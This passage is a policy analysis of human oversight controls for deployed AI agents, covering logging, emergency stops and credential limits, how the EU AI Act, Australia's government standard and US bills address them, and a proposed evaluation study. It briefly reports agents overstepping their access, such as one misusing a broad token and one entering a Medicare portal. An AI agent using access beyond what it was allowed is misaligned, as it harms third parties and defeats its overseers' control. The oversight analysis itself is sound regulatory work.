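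| Logging | 10 give detailed action traces with visible reasoning; 6 summarise the reasoning without detailed tool traces; 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits |
| Stop | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 run autonomously with no documented stop |
| Limited access | 8 limit what their tools may do; 9 document a sandbox or similar isolation |

Stop controls are therefore fairly common, and detailed traces are much less common. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The two approval figures don't add up to a total. For example, HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

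Staufer and colleagues took these figures from documents and did not test the agents, so an emergency stop that they counted may not work, and a developer may have built one without publishing anything about it. They also studied products rather than deployments, and two businesses may set up the same product very differently. Chu cites the Index for a claim that fewer than 20% of enterprise deployments monitor agents across sessions, but a study of 30 products can't establish that.

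Of the 240 entries on safety in the Index, 135 had no public information. Staufer and colleagues take this as a sign that voluntary reporting is insufficient. The missing information is better evidence for requiring developers to disclose their controls than for requiring them to adopt any particular control.

Surveys by consultants and security vendors are weaker evidence still. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. Answers to a survey about controls would also be hard to interpret, because a manager who ticks "human oversight" may mean only that someone on the organisational chart is responsible for the agent.

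### Which agents the EU AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to make such controls legal duties. The Act does not define an agent, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents fit its definition of an AI system. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use appears in a list called Annex III, which includes recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws.

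The refund agent is not high-risk by default, even if the shop has EU customers. It would become high-risk if the shop also used it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that a company that changes a system's purpose in this way may take on the duties of a provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market. Otherwise the shop would be a deployer, an organisation that uses the system.

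The draft guidelines read the high-risk category quite broadly. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent may count as high-risk. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) adds that agents that feed data to a decision-making system are classified together with it. But a person who runs an agent on a private inbox has no deployer duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

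### What the Act requires for each gap

For high-risk agents, the Act deals directly with three of the five gaps:

| Gap | Articles | What they require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human approval | 14, 26 | competent people who can override or reverse the system's output | which actions need approval first |
| No usable log | 12, 19, 26 | automatic records, kept for at least six months | which details to record |
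| No emergency stop | 14, 26 | a stop that brings the system to a safe state | how fast it must work and how often to drill it |
| Uncontrolled prompts | 12, indirectly | records that help identify a "substantial modification" | smaller edits |
| Broad credentials | 15, indirectly | resilience against tampering by unauthorised parties | which permissions an agent may hold |

Chu's statement that the Act "does not mandate agentic action logging" is right for the shop's agent but too strong for a high-risk one. Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring operation. An agent does harm through its tool calls, so a log without them could hardly serve those purposes.

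Chu also claims, more narrowly, that no rule requires logs detailed enough to trace responsibility through a long series of tool calls. This is easier to defend, since Article 12 lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads Article 12 as more demanding, and argues that even a log of tool calls and model versions falls short because many failures arise from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is right.

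Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to find. But each duty covers only logs under that party's control, so a company that rents its agent should check who holds them. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it.

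The rules on oversight fit agents less well. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy. The people responsible must be able to understand the system, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Apart from a two-person check for remote biometric identification, the article doesn't say when a person must approve an action beforehand. Chu objects that the article doesn't make clear which steps of a 30-step plan need a human, and Gardhouse and colleagues find it poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

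*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) offers a way around this problem. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and the paper argues that oversight can't be effective if it only reacts to an agent's actions. People should therefore also set limits before the agent starts and inspect its work afterwards. This fits the evidence on approval, where a clear statement of scope helped more than another approval prompt. Under this reading, a company would also be unable to meet the duty by appointing a trained, named supervisor who approves everything.

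None of these articles mentions prompts. The nearest rule covers substantial modifications. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* limits these to changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. Telling a recruitment agent to reject anyone with a career gap might qualify, but rewording its emails would not. Article 17, on quality management, also requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, which is a good reason to record every prompt edit.

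The Act also doesn't set limits on credentials. Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for applying Article 15 to agents must address the agents' privileges and require limits on them to be enforced outside the model. That standard was still an unpublished draft in early 2026. The Act's wording on tampering is also aimed at attackers, but no attacker was involved when the PocketOS agent misused a broad token.

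### A law that is waiting for its standards

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability and oversight but does not prescribe how to build them. This partly answers the worry about fixed rules, since a company could replace human approval with a better check as long as oversight remained effective. But companies then need standards that define what is good enough, and those standards are late.

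The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons it gives are delays in preparing the standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force.

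Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so an organisation with an older recruitment agent will have an incentive to describe its prompt edits as minor. Regulators would need a record of the edits to challenge that description.

### Australia's standard for government agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has extended its technical standard for AI in government with a standard for agents. It asks government agencies to build approvals and clear decision points into an agent's work, control access to its tools, and monitor changes to what it is authorised to do. It also asks for kill switches, a way to restore the last safe state, and secure decommissioning, so that agents no longer in use don't keep their access.

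The standard deals with credentials and stops more directly than the EU's articles do. It is weaker on prompts, and its closest provisions to version control are rollback and monitoring for drift. It also calls for "transparent, auditable reasoning logs", but relying on these alone would be risky because a model's stated reasoning can be misleading.

The agency describes its advice as best-practice guidance, and it covers only the government's own agents, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal from outside. The guidance could still influence private companies, because a supplier that builds a reliable emergency stop for a government agency can sell them the same product.

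### What the US bills would ask of deployers

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. All three focus on the companies that develop the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Transformer reports that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for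 their models' unintended actions against third parties.

As Transformer describes them, none of these would make the shop require approval for refunds, keep a log or test a stop. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to addressing the externality argument, but it would hold the model's developer liable for harm that may have depended on which credential the shop chose. Developers might respond by demanding better controls in their contracts with customers.

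Other bills may apply more directly to deployed agents. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reports that Senator Mark Warner's July package covers consumer AI agents. The newsletter also describes an AI Kill Switch Act, introduced days after the attack on Hugging Face.

### A comparison that could settle it

The EU's staggered dates offer a chance to measure what duties achieve. Researchers could record how often high-risk agents and similar unregulated ones cause harm, before and after December 2027. Some companies may sell the same agent for screening job applicants, which is high-risk, and for sorting sales leads, which generally isn't. The estimated effect of the law would be:

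effect = (R₂ − R₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

If the yearly share of regulated agents that cause a harmful incident fell from 2% to 1% after the law took effect, while the share for unregulated agents fell from 2% to 1.5%, the law would account for half a percentage point of the drop among regulated agents. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers would need about 20,000 agents in each group in each period for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, so regulators would probably have to collect the data.

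The study should also count customer complaints, payment disputes and court claims in both groups, because only the regulated organisations have to log and report incidents. Companies might apply the EU's rules to all their agents, in which case the study would find no difference between the groups even if the law had improved both.

The study should measure the operator's own losses separately from harm to other people. If Chu is right, unregulated operators will already limit their own losses fairly well but neglect harm to others, and the law will mainly reduce that harm. If both kinds of harm are equally common among unregulated agents, the problem may be ignorance or lack of skill, and good guidance might work nearly as well as a legal duty.

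Unannounced inspections could test the worry about paperwork much sooner. Inspectors could choose organisations at random and plant a harmful request in a copy of each agent with its real powers disabled. They would then ask staff to stop the agent and reconstruct what it did. If organisations with complete files did no better than the rest, regulators should require this drill instead of the files.
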